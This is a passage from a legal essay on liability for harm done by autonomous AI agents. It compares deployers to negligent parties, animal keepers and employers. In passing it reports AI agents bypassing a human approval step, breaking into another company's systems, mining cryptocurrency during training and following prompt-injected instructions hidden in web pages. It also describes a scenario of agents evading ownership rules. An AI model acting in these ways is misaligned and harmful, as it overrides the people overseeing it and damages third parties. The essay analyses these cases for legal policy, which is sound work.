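This argument defines the type of harm very broadly. A deployer can foresee losing its own money on bad trades without foreseeing that strangers will lose theirs. The courts have also found it hard to separate the type of harm from the way it happens. A year after *Hughes*, in *Doughty v Turner*, the English Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a worker who was burned when a lid fell into a vat of hot liquid and set off an eruption. A splash was foreseeable, but the chemical reaction that caused the eruption was not. The worker and the boy in *Hughes* were both burned by a foreseeable source of heat, but only the boy recovered damages.

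Some members of the Singapore group argued more simply that agents' unpredictability is itself foreseeable, because everyone in the industry knows that agents sometimes behave unexpectedly. How much freedom to give an agent is also a choice. One member described an agent that had fixed a software bug and needed approval from the head of engineering to release the fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way round the approval step. A company that has seen this happen should expect that an agent might get past another safeguard.

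Taken to its limit, this answer would make every loss foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement would exclude nothing. The group recognised that a court would still need a defined type of harm. A better version of the answer relies on past incidents. When the group published its paper in May 2026, a hack by a booking assistant may have seemed far-fetched. The Hugging Face breach followed in July. That breach grew out of a hacking test with weakened safeguards, so it is not identical to the booking assistant case. But developers and deployers now have good reason to expect that an agent might break into another company's systems to finish a task.

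California has settled part of the dispute by statute. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it acted on its own. This should prevent a deployer from treating its agent as an independent wrongdoer.

AB 316 still allows other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and lets a defendant point to the fault of others. Y could still argue in California that nobody could have foreseen the hack. Judges will have to separate this argument from the one AB 316 forbids, which may be difficult when both depend on the agent's unexpected behaviour. The law also creates no new duty of care, so it would not help the traders recover their $3m.

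### Losses that nobody could have prevented

Suppose Alice, Y and the other companies all took reasonable care, and the agent hacked Z anyway. IMDA's group accepted that this could happen. Z would then have no claim in negligence, even if the hack was foreseeable, because nobody was careless.

For critics of the view, this is its most serious weakness. Imagine 200 companies that each run a trading agent with every precaution a court would require. Each agent still has a 0.5% chance per year of breaking into a data supplier's systems and doing $1m of damage. The expected harm is:

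200 × 0.005 × $1m = $1m a year

The data suppliers bear the whole cost. Each company imposes an expected cost of $5,000 a year on them but has no financial reason to consider it. A company would therefore run an agent that earned it only $3,000 a year, even though society would be $2,000 a year better off without the agent.

Supporters can reply that negligence law covers more of this gap than it seems to. A company can be careless in deciding to use an agent at all, or in giving it more access than its task requires. A trading company that gave its agent open internet access it didn't need might lose on that ground alone. The standard of care also rises as better safeguards become available. When an accident is nobody's fault, the law has usually left the loss with the victim. The insurance argument from the California gas leak case applies here too, since a data supplier can insure its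 own servers.

Some of the Singapore lawyers also warned that strict liability would expose companies to open-ended claims and treat those that invested in safety no better than those that did not. The second objection is overstated, since a company with a safer agent would have fewer accidents to pay for. Others in the group replied that a company that releases an agent it knows to be unpredictable should not escape liability just because it was careful.

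The reply rebuts the claim that existing law leaves a general gap in liability. It is less convincing for highly autonomous agents, where many accidents may happen even when companies are careful. According to A&O Shearman, even Lavy and colleagues acknowledge that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops.

The Singapore group left open who should bear such losses, but suggested considering whether those who carry the risk also share in the benefits. In the trading example, the company and its funder stood to profit from the agent. The data supplier had nothing to gain and would bear the full $1m if the company had been careful.

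## The view that the deployer should answer as an animal's keeper

If the trading company took every reasonable precaution, negligence law leaves the data supplier with its $1m loss. Keeper liability, the liability of an animal's owner or holder for the harm it does, could lead to a different result. Like AI agents, animals act on their own, but they own nothing and nobody can sue them. Courts and legislatures settled long ago when an animal's keeper should pay, and some writers think the deployer of an AI agent should be liable on similar terms.

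### Tigers, dogs and a frightened horse

In English and American law, the keeper of a wild animal, such as a tiger, is strictly liable for the harm it does, but the keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if they knew it had a dangerous tendency. Lawyers call this knowledge requirement the scienter rule, from the Latin for "knowingly". Americans also call it the one-bite rule, because many owners first learn that their dog is dangerous when it bites someone.

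The standard American statement is in the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of state case law, which Dog Bite Law's *Restatement of Torts* calls "highly influential". Under section 22 of the third Restatement, the owner or possessor of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it causes. An animal counts as wild if people have not generally domesticated its kind and it is likely to injure someone unless restrained. For other animals, section 23 imposes strict liability only if the owner knows, or has reason to know, that the animal has a dangerous tendency abnormal for its category, and the harm results from that tendency. According to an official comment quoted in Michalski's *How to Sue a Robot* (2018), the animal need not be vicious.

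England's *Animals Act 1971* has a similar structure. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. The keeper of such an animal is liable even without knowing of the danger. For any other animal, the claimant has to prove three things:

- The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe.
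- That likelihood came from characteristics not normally found in the species, or not normally found "except at particular times or in particular circumstances".
- The keeper, or an employee in charge of the animal, knew of those characteristics.

The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, considered the second requirement in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). One night in 1996, something terrified three horses in a Devon field. They pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one and ran about a mile to a main road, where one hit Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge found that the owners had fenced the field properly, so the negligence claim failed. The owners argued that they were not strictly liable either, because any horse would bolt if it was frightened enough.

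The keepers lost by three votes to two, as Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* reports. Horses do not normally bolt, but they do in particular circumstances, and the majority held that this was enough to make the keepers liable. Lord Nicholls set out the policy arguments on both sides. Someone who keeps an animal they know can be dangerous should perhaps bear the risk, but the risks of ordinary animals could also be part of "the normal give and take of life". He left that choice to Parliament.

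Anyone who copies the Act for AI will also copy its faults. A Court of Appeal judge in *Turnbull v Warrener* called the drafting of the rule on non-dangerous species "grotesque". The government consulted on reform in 2009, but no change followed (Mulheron, 2016, *Liability for Animals*).

### Working animals and the Roman right of surrender

Under section 833 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*, in LawEuro's English translation, a keeper is liable if an animal kills or injures a person or damages a thing, even if the keeper did not know the animal was dangerous. If the animal is domestic and serves the keeper's occupation, business or subsistence, the keeper can escape liability by proving reasonable care, or by proving that care would have made no difference. Switzerland's *Code of Obligations* (1911) gives every keeper a similar defence.

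If the German exception applied to AI agents, a company that trades for profit could argue that its agent was a working animal and rely on the defence, but a hobbyist who ran the same agent for fun could not. The law would, oddly, be stricter with the hobbyist, who probably had less money at stake and less expertise.

Under Roman law, from the time of the Twelve Tables in the fifth century BC, the owner of a four-footed animal that did harm could either pay for the damage or hand the animal over to the victim. The owner could therefore never lose more than the animal was worth. Liability passed to any new owner, so the victim sued whoever owned the animal when the case began.

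Suppose the trading company could surrender its agent along with the agent's trading account, which holds $200,000. The data supplier would get $200,000 and some software, even though the company has $1.7m and could pay the whole $1m. Deployers would soon leave very little in their agents' accounts. Michalski similarly predicts that if robots were treated as separate subsidiaries, owners would build cheap ones that control few assets.

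Surrender also worked because an owner who handed over an ox no longer had it. A deployer, however, can hand over one copy of an agent and keep running another, and usually has no right to transfer the underlying model. A more useful modern version would require the deployer to pay damages and also hand over the agent's passwords and logs, so that the victim could stop the agent and find out what it had done.

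| Rule | Must the keeper have known of the danger? | Does careful keeping excuse? |
|---|---|---|
| England, dangerous species | No | No |
| England, other animals | Yes | No |
| US Restatement, wild animals | No | No |
| US Restatement, other animals | Yes, or have had reason to know | No |
| Germany, working domestic animals | No | Yes, if the keeper proves it |
| Germany, all other animals | No | No |
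| Switzerland | No | Yes, if the keeper proves it |
| Rome, four-footed domestic animals | No | No, but the owner could surrender the animal |

### The proposals to treat agents as animals

In *The First Byte Rule* (2023), a law review note, Nichols compares AI systems to dogs, another non-human intelligence that supports people. Nichols argues that the reasons behind animal liability laws also apply to AI, so courts should use the same rules. Businesses could then predict what they might owe, and judges would have precedents to follow. One of Nichols's examples of harm is a customer service bot that misleads a consumer, which would usually cost the consumer only money.

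*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) is mainly about crimes that agents might commit by hiring unwitting people, but it also proposes a new law based on the Animals Act. The user who releases an agent would be its keeper, and would be strictly liable after losing control of an agent they knew to be dangerous, for example because it lacked safeguards.

Krook would require knowledge even for dangerous agents, which is a bigger change to the Act than Krook suggests. Under the Act, the keeper of a tiger is liable even if they believed it was harmless. Krook concedes that a user would therefore probably not be liable if the agent had never misbehaved before.

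Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, accepts that AI systems and animals are both unpredictable but rejects the analogy because any division of AI systems into wild and domestic would be arbitrary. Every system is domesticated in a technical sense, since programmers have trained it for some task, yet even a system with an innocent purpose can behave unpredictably. Lior adds that the distinction has little value because both categories would most likely lead to strict liability. But a domestic animal's keeper is strictly liable only after learning of the danger, and so often avoids paying for a first accident that a wild animal's keeper would have to pay for.

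Lior's second reason is that people create AI systems to serve human purposes, whereas animals have needs and desires of their own. A horse that bolts has stopped doing what its owner wants, while the models that broke into Hugging Face were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had set them. But this difference seems to be a reason to treat deployers more strictly than horse owners, since the deployer chose the goal that led to the harm. Lior does favour strict liability, but argues for it by comparing the AI system to an employee.

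### Who keeps an agent, and who keeps an abandoned one

Under the Animals Act, a keeper is anyone who owns the animal or has it in their possession, so one animal can have several keepers. This definition works badly for an agent that runs on a developer's servers. The developer owns the model and physically holds it, while the deployer has an account, a set of instructions and the passwords that let the agent trade. Read literally, the definition could make OpenAI a keeper of every agent that runs on ChatGPT.

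German law has a better test. A person keeps an animal by taking responsibility for its care, supervision or control, according to a guide by the Lifescape Project. In the example, this test points to the trading company, because it sets the agent's goals and can switch it off. The funder would not be a keeper on either test, just as a shareholder in a circus is not the keeper of its elephants. German law also holds anyone who contracts to supervise an animal liable for the harm it causes, unless they took reasonable care. A similar rule could cover a firm that runs agents for clients.

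Legal systems differ most over animals that nobody keeps any longer. The Roman jurist Ulpian wrote that the victim of an escaped bear could not sue its former owner, because the owner lost ownership when the bear escaped. Germany's special rule for keepers also excludes ownerless animals, though a victim can still sue under the general law. In England, by contrast, when an animal no longer has an owner or possessor, its last keeper remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one.

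According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), this might matter for agents that have their own cryptocurrency wallets and pay for their own computing on networks that no single company can shut down. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs such agents, which also create successors. If an agent's owner dies or loses the passwords, the agent can carry on trading. It stops when its money runs out, but anyone can revive it by sending more, even decades later. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral, and point out that the law treats harm by feral animals as nobody's responsibility.

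The English rule would prevent part of this problem. A deployer who lost interest in an agent, or threw away the password, would still be liable for what it did next. Deployers would therefore have a reason to build a shutdown mechanism into an agent before releasing it. A security firm that captured a stray agent to prevent damage would not become its keeper, because the Act protects people who take in an animal for that purpose.

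The rule is less useful if the last keeper no longer exists. When a person dies in England, their property passes to whoever administers the estate, who could become an agent's keeper without knowing it existed. When a company dissolves, its remaining property normally passes to the Crown. The Animals Act binds the Crown, so under a similar law for agents the Crown might become the keeper of a trading bot, at least until it disclaimed the property.

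Hu and Fangting imagine a technical standard, dated 2035, that would require every such agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They then try to defeat the standard. In their last scenario, an agent hires people to pass identity checks for it, registers a fictitious human as its heir, and in effect inherits itself. This is speculative design rather than a legal proposal, but it shows a weakness in any rule that relies on a named keeper, because a victim can recover nothing from a keeper who doesn't exist.

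### Whether a general-purpose model is a tiger or a dog

*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) notes that AI's creators admit they do not know what it is capable of, which is a reason to treat it like a wild animal. Henson's argument concerns a related American doctrine, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, but people are wary of wild animals partly for the same reason.

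The English definition weighs against strict liability, because it requires an animal to be both dangerous and not commonly domesticated. Lord Nicholls explained that a horse fails the second requirement, and a bull would too. Robinhood already lets ordinary customers trade through agents, so a court could easily regard agents as commonly domesticated. The more popular agents became, the harder it would be to hold their keepers strictly liable, however much damage they did. The American definition doesn't help either, because an agent that can only trade is unlikely to injure anybody.

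Classifying a whole species also ignores differences between individuals. In a 1957 English case, a small dog frightened some circus elephants, which injured two people. The judge accepted that the elephants were tame but held the circus strictly liable because elephants as a species counted as dangerous. A deployer who had spent heavily on making one agent safe might find it equally hard to accept strict liability based on the agent's type.

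A narrower category would make more sense. The Animals Act allows for this, since its definition of a species includes sub-species and varieties. An official comment on section 23 of the Restatement suggests that courts might one day treat one sex of a species as especially dangerous. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh*, a 2015 Washington State case, a man injured by a ram asked the court to treat rams this way, but it declined to change the rule. A legislature would probably have to create such a category for AI.

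Whether a deployer is strictly liable, as the keeper of a dangerous animal is, should depend on what the agent can do, not on the model it runs on. A model that suggests trades for a person to approve can do little harm to strangers. The same model is far more dangerous if it can write and run code on the open internet without approval. Unlike a tiger's keeper, who can't remove the danger without losing much of what makes the animal a tiger, a deployer can often withdraw a permission the agent doesn't need, and would then no longer be strictly liable.

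### What a safety report tells the keeper

If most agents count as domestic animals, a victim has to show that the deployer knew of a dangerous tendency. Developers often publish safety test results, including the ways a model misbehaved. Krook mentions a paper in which researchers at Alibaba disclosed that an agent had started mining cryptocurrency during training, although its task didn't require it. Anyone who deployed that model after reading the paper would know that it might take other people's computing power.

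The English Act requires actual knowledge, so a report that the deployer never opened would probably not be enough. The American phrase "reason to know" covers a person who has information from which a reasonable person would infer the danger. That might include a deployer who received the report with the licence but never read it. A deployer with no such information would not have to look for it.

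A report that a model sometimes ignores instructions might also be too general for a court to treat as knowledge of a tendency to place false orders. If every model has the same fault, an American defendant could argue that the tendency is normal for the category and so falls outside section 23.

*Mirvahedy* largely removes this last difficulty in England. If agents behave well until an obstacle blocks their task, and some then break into other people's systems, they look very much like horses that are calm until something frightens them. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), the Court of Appeal accepted that a keeper who knows how horses in general behave in such circumstances can have the necessary knowledge, even without a past incident involving the particular horse. On that approach, a deployer who had followed the news about Hugging Face might already know enough.

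### The reward for not looking

A rule based on actual knowledge gives deployers a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose an agent has a hidden flaw that creates a 10% chance each year that it will break into a supplier's systems and do $1m of damage. A $10,000 test would find the flaw and $20,000 of work would remove it. A deployer who skips the test doesn't know of the flaw, so the supplier bears the whole expected loss of $100,000 a year. A deployer who runs the test must then spend another $20,000 to remove the flaw or accept liability. The rule could also make a model with a thin safety report more attractive to deployers than one whose developer had tested it thoroughly.

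Frequent updates add to the problem. A dog that has bitten someone remains the same dog, but a deployer may replace an agent's model every few months and could argue that each new model has no record of causing harm.

The usual fix is to hold keepers liable for dangers that a reasonable keeper would have discovered. Many American states already do this for dogs, according to Crain's *Understanding the "One-Bite" Rule for Dogs*. Others make owners liable for bites regardless of what they knew, or apply ordinary negligence. New York's highest court applied the reasonable-keeper test in *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025), where a dog had bitten a postal worker. The owners denied knowing that it might bite, but other postal workers gave sworn statements about the dog. Pospis Law's *NY Court of Appeals Permits Negligence Claims Arising From Animal-Related Injuries* explains that the court held that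 a jury could find that the owners should have known. The court also restored ordinary negligence claims against owners of domestic animals, which it had barred since 2006, according to Russell and Mann's *Court Overrules Bard and Restores Negligence Liability for Domestic Animal Attacks* (2025).

With this fix, a deployer who skips the test faces the expected $100,000, so it would rather spend $30,000 on the test. An agent's keeper would also have more incidents to learn from than a dog's keeper, because thousands of deployers may run the same model and one published incident can put all of them on notice. A court could then require them to check each new version for the old version's faults.

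Although the scienter rule and negligence both depend on what a reasonable person would have done, they differ once the keeper knows, or should know, of the danger. A careful deployer then has a complete defence in negligence but none under the scienter rule. In the earlier example of 200 careful companies, if the risk was discoverable, each company would have to count the expected $5,000 a year of harm as its own cost, and any company that earned less than that from its agent would switch it off.

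### A tame agent that a stranger deceives

An agent might run for a year without trouble until a stranger hides instructions in a web page. The agent reads them while collecting market news and uses its passwords to delete a supplier's files. It had shown no tendency to attack anyone, and the real wrongdoer is the stranger.

Roman law would probably have excused the keeper, because the victim of a provoked animal had to sue whoever had provoked it. English law is much stricter. The Animals Act gives keepers a defence if the victim was wholly at fault, accepted the risk or was trespassing, but has no defence for the act of a third party. Two barristers quoted in Litigation Letter's *Strict liability for loose horses* concluded from the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Mirvahedy* that an owner is liable even if the horse bolts into traffic because someone fired a gun. Under the same rule, being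 easily deceived by hidden text could be a characteristic that an agent displays "in particular circumstances". If so, a deployer who knew of it would be liable.

American law is less certain. Under the second Restatement, an animal's possessor remains liable despite a third person's unexpected conduct if that conduct was innocent, negligent or reckless. The Restatement does not mention deliberate conduct, which would include planting hidden instructions.

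Switzerland and Germany let the victim recover from the animal's keeper and the keeper recover from the wrongdoer. In Switzerland, the keeper has a claim against someone who provoked the animal. In Germany, a third party who is also liable must bear the whole loss as between the two of them. This is also the fairest arrangement when someone deceives an agent, even though that person will often be anonymous and the deployer will often recover nothing. The deployer, unlike the supplier, could have limited what the agent read and what its passwords gave access to.

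### Lost money and straying cattle

Keeper liability developed from cases of bites, kicks and trampled crops. Sections 22 and 23 of the Restatement cover only physical harm. The model jury instructions in Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003) similarly describe the special animal rules as governing "physical harm to persons or property". The German rule covers death, injury and damage to a thing, which the Civil Code defines as a physical object. A German claimant whose files were deleted would therefore have to argue that the deletion damaged the machine that stored them.

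The English Act leaves slightly more room for claims for financial loss, because it provides only that damage "includes" death and injury. But courts would probably still be reluctant, as they usually are, to compensate purely financial loss. A legislature that adapted animal law to agents would therefore have to cover such loss expressly. If it covered all such loss, a deployer whose agent accidentally distorted a share price could face the unlimited liability that Cardozo feared, owing money to everyone who had traded, even without having been careless.

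The Act's rules on straying livestock come closer to what is needed, though Nichols, Krook and Lior all concentrate on dangerous animals. If cattle stray onto someone else's land, the person in possession of them is liable for damage to the land and to property on it. The landowner doesn't have to prove that the cattle were dangerous or that anyone knew they might stray. The landowner can also recover the reasonable cost of keeping the livestock and of "ascertaining to whom it belongs", a problem Hugging Face also had with its intruder.

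Under the same rules, damage does not count as the landowner's own fault merely because a fence would have prevented it. An equivalent rule for agents would stop a deployer from escaping liability by arguing that the victim could have had better security. A court could still reduce the damages if the victim had been careless in some other way.

An agent that enters a computer system without permission has strayed much as livestock do. A rule modelled on the one for straying livestock would avoid the argument over wild and domestic species, and would not reward ignorance. It would also limit claims to those whose systems the agent had entered. In the example, the data supplier could recover its $1m from the company's remaining $1.7m, however careful the company had been. The other traders could not use the rule to recover their $3m, because the agent never entered their systems.

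## The view that the deployer should answer as an employer does

Several legal writers want deployers to answer for AI agents much as employers answer for their employees. If the company had employed a human trader who deliberately placed the same false orders, it would probably be vicariously liable for the other traders' $3m loss, even if its managers had supervised the employee carefully. A rule modelled on straying livestock would leave the other traders with that loss.

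### How an employer becomes liable for a worker

The American version of the rule appears in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the law on people who act for others. A claimant has to prove that a worker committed a tort, that the worker was the defendant's employee, and that the tort fell within the scope of employment. Under section 7.07, a worker is an employee if the employer controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of the work. The scope of employment includes assigned work but not an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

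English judges apply a similar test, which the UK Supreme Court restated in 2023 in a case about an elder of the Jehovah's Witnesses. The relationship must be employment or "akin to" it, and the wrong must be closely connected with what the worker was authorised to do. A formal employment contract, which an AI agent lacks, is not essential. In *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), the court held the ministry liable after a prisoner working in a prison kitchen carelessly dropped a sack of rice on the catering manager.

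Vicarious liability passes on whatever liability the worker has, so it does not remove the limits on claims for lost money. An employee who carelessly distorted a share price would normally owe other traders nothing, so the employer would owe them nothing either. But an employer can be liable for money lost through an employee's fraud. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a law firm's managing clerk tricked a widow into signing her cottages over to him. The House of Lords made the firm pay, although the partners were innocent and had gained nothing.

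### When the worker is an independent contractor

A company is not normally liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, such as a self-employed plumber who floods the office next door. The traditional test is whether the company controls how the worker does the job or only specifies the result.

Read literally, this test would make many AI agents contractors. In *Acting with AI* (2026), Yao describes a common arrangement in which the human controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". Mukherjee and Chang argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) that when an agent's actions are autonomous and hard to foresee, an employer may lack the control that vicarious liability requires. A deployer might escape liability by giving up control.

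Courts have not applied the control test so literally to skilled workers. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), the English Court of Appeal held a hospital liable for negligent treatment by its salaried staff, although no manager could have told the surgeon how to operate. Denning, one of the judges, reasoned that employers are liable because they choose their staff and can dismiss them, not because they can control how the work is done. A deployer also chooses its agent and can stop using it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a deployer who can configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably satisfies the control test too.

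The UK Supreme Court also looked beyond control in *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020). The bank had sent job applicants to a doctor for medical examinations, and 126 of them alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The bank arranged the appointments and supplied the form he filled in. It was still not liable, because the doctor was in business on his own account. An AI agent looks much more like an employee on this test:

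| | The doctor in *Barclays* | An employed trader | An AI trading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets paid for the work | The doctor, per examination | The trader, by salary | The developer, by licence or usage fee |
| Free to refuse work | Yes | Rarely | Only where its training or settings make it refuse |
| Has a business of its own | Yes | No | No |
| Can insure itself or pay damages | Yes | To a limited extent | No |

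The contractor exception normally leaves someone liable for what the worker does. If a plumbing firm's employee causes a flood, a victim who cannot sue the customer can sue the firm. A deployer could argue that the exception applies because it hired the developer, which certainly is in business on its own account. But it would be hard to justify an exception that protected the deployer because the agent was too independent, and left the victim with only the agent to sue.

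Even someone who hires a contractor can be liable for their own carelessness in doing so. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply two such claims to AI agents, negligent selection and negligent supervision. If an agent picks other agents to do parts of its task, they would usually treat a bad choice as a failure of supervision by the human who started the first agent. Because both claims require negligence, a careful deployer would not be liable under either.

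### Why the loss should fall on whoever chose the worker

Lior argues for the employer comparison on practical grounds. The victim can do little to avoid a harmful agent, and the agent cannot pay. The person it works for can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use it. Lior thinks that under comparisons with animals or products, the victim would also seek payment from the human in control, since the animal or product cannot pay.

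The economist and lawyer Alan Sykes worked out the underlying argument for human workers in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984). If workers could pay for all the harm they caused, it would matter much less whether the law held them or their employers liable. A worker with a 1% chance each year of causing a stranger a $500,000 loss would demand about $5,000 more in annual pay if they had to bear that risk, so the employer would bear the expected cost either way.

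Most workers could not pay $500,000. One with savings of $20,000 risks losing only that much, and so would demand only about $200 more:

expected harm: 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000
the worker's expected payment: 0.01 × $20,000 = $200

Without vicarious liability, the employer would treat a $5,000 risk as if it cost $200, and would take on too much dangerous work. Vicarious liability makes the employer bear the full cost. An AI agent is the extreme case because it has no savings and demands no pay for taking risks.

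Sykes also recognised that if the employer pays, a worker who could have paid something has less reason to be careful, and the employer may not be able to watch closely enough to make up for this. This problem largely does not arise with an AI agent, which has no money to lose. The argument still depends on an employer who can pay, and the small trading company can pay only part of what its agent's victims lost.

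*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), by the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, starts from the problem that many legal rules depend on intent, which AI programs lack in the human sense. People might therefore avoid liability by using a program where they would once have used a person. Ayres and Balkin would judge the program's behaviour by objective standards, such as reasonable care or a presumption that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of an act. They would hold the people and organisations using the program liable, because they think replacing a human agent with software should not reduce the care owed to others.

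Agency law offers less help with controlling an AI agent in the first place. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1m on a retail website. The user leaves out most of the limits a human assistant would take for granted. With a human, the user could offer a bonus, check the work or threaten to sue. Kolt doubts that such methods will work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. This weakens the comparison with an employer but doesn't defeat it, because a deployer who can't control an agent by threatening dismissal can still restrict its access or choose not to use it.

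In their work on law-following AI, Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that agency law also assumes human agents "maintain an independent obligation to follow the law", as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes them. An employee who breaks into a computer for an employer risks prison, and so has a reason to refuse. An AI agent has no such duty, so its user could benefit from illegal acts that a human would have refused to commit. O'Keefe and his co-authors want developers to design agents that refuse to act illegally even when it would serve the user. This would prevent some losses, but the victims of other losses would still need someone to sue.

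### A worker that cannot commit a wrong

The main legal obstacle is that a claimant must first prove a tort. A tort is a breach of a legal duty, and only legal persons owe legal duties. Lavy and colleagues therefore rule out vicarious liability for what an AI system does. American agency law presents a similar obstacle. The Restatement definition that Kolt quotes requires both sides to agree to the relationship, and under an official comment, computer programs are tools and cannot be agents. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but it does not turn the AI's act into a tort.

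A company can reduce its liability by replacing its staff with AI agents. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who uses AI agents instead of employees and leaves them to run the business without oversight. A firm with ten human traders is vicariously liable if any of them commits fraud. If it replaces them with ten agents, it no longer employs any traders for whose fraud it would be vicariously liable.

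Courts have sometimes held employers vicariously liable for workers whom the victim could not sue. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), a husband driving for his employer had injured his wife. New York law did not then let a wife sue her husband for such an injury, but Cardozo held that she could sue the employer. The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Broom v Morgan* (1953). These cases do not remove the obstacle for AI, because the husband in each had broken a duty of care, and an AI agent owes no such duty.

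Roman law went further and, as Mukherjee and Chang describe, held masters liable for business done by slaves, whom it did not recognise as legal persons. A master who had ordered a transaction was liable for all of it. For other transactions connected with a fund that the slave managed, the master was liable only up to the fund's value. That limit has the same weakness as the right to surrender an animal, but the Roman rule shows that a legal system can hold one person liable for the acts of another who has no legal personality.

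*How to Count AIs* (2026) would avoid the problem by putting each agent inside a legal entity, an "A-corp", whose owners would normally have limited liability. It suggests considering stronger vicarious liability, or removing the limit, if experience shows that victims need more protection. But an agent inside a company still cannot commit a tort, so the law would have to treat the agent's acts as the company's own.

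Leaving the AI out also affects how people divide the blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI in two accident scenarios each. Of these jurors, 36% gave the AI some of the blame. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked for the fault to be divided again without it. Where the AI had received a share, some of it moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the measure.

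Such a shift could be expensive for the victim. Suppose a juror assigns the AI 30% of the fault for a $1m loss, then moves a third of that share to the victim. Where the law reduces damages in proportion to the victim's fault, the victim would lose $100,000 in damages. If the AI counted as the deployer's employee, the deployer would bear the whole 30%. However, the participants decided alone and online, whereas a real jury might discuss the shift and correct it.

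### Judging the act as if a human had done it

A legislature could remove the obstacle by telling courts to ask whether the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if a human had done it. Rhode Island legislators have tried this twice. In 2025, Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored S 358 to cover cases where an AI "does something harmful that the user never intended", as Gu put it in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). A Senate committee held the bill for further study that March, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead from 20 June.

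Carson also introduced a House bill with the same title, H 5224. The bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025), would have made developers liable for certain injuries to non-users "regardless of the degree of care they exercised". It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100m, and some models derived from them.

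Carson's 2026 bill, H 8052, drops both the size threshold and the restriction to non-users. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) would make a developer liable if its AI causes an injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it. The developer would not be liable if a user, or a company that had modified the system, intended the conduct or negligently caused it.

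Under the bill, the court presumes that the AI had the relevant state of mind if a person who took similar actions in similar circumstances would have had it. The developer can rebut this with evidence, but not by arguing that AI systems are incapable of having mental states. The developer also has a complete defence if the AI met the standard of care for humans doing the same work, or if it merely performed worse than the user expected, a defence that would usually cover bad trades.

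H 8052 has not become law. The House Judiciary Committee held it for further study on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) reported in July that a House-only bill for people injured by AI had failed. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), whose members employ about 231,000 people, had opposed H 8052, arguing that it would create strict liability. Under the bill, how careful the developer had been would not matter, but the victim would still have to show that the AI had behaved worse than the law allows a human to.

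The presumption could help the traders who lost $3m, because a person who repeatedly placed large orders and cancelled them just before anyone could accept would probably have meant to mislead the market. The 2025 House bill required the kind of harm that supports an ordinary negligence claim, which might have excluded purely financial losses. H 8052 omits that condition, but it refers throughout to "injuries" without defining the word, so a court might still reject the traders' claims.

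Comparing software with a person can also mislead a court. Ordinary trading programs cancel most of their orders because prices keep changing. A person who cancelled orders at that rate would look like a manipulator, so a court that took the comparison too literally could presume fraud from normal trading. The developer would need records showing why the agent cancelled its orders.

Both Rhode Island bills make the developer pay. A law based on employment would keep the human standard but apply it to the deployer. Missouri's *HB 1769* is closer to this in one respect. It would declare that no AI system is a person and make the owner or user who "directed or employed" the system responsible for harm.

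### Duties that a deployer cannot hand over

English law already holds some defendants liable without a wrong by an employee. One basis is the non-delegable duty, which is a duty to make sure that care is taken, whoever does the work. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury at a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The Supreme Court held that the council would be liable if the contractors had been negligent, even though they were not its employees.

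Lavy and colleagues apply this idea to AI in their final statement. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports the example of a public hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, though it can ask the developer to contribute. According to Mishcon de Reya, whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable even if they were not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

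This would rarely help the victims of a trading agent. The claimant in *Woodland* was a child in the council's care, and the court limited such duties mainly to vulnerable or dependent people whom the defendant had already undertaken to protect. The trading company had no relationship with the data supplier before the break-in, and it owed no protection to the people who bought the same shares.

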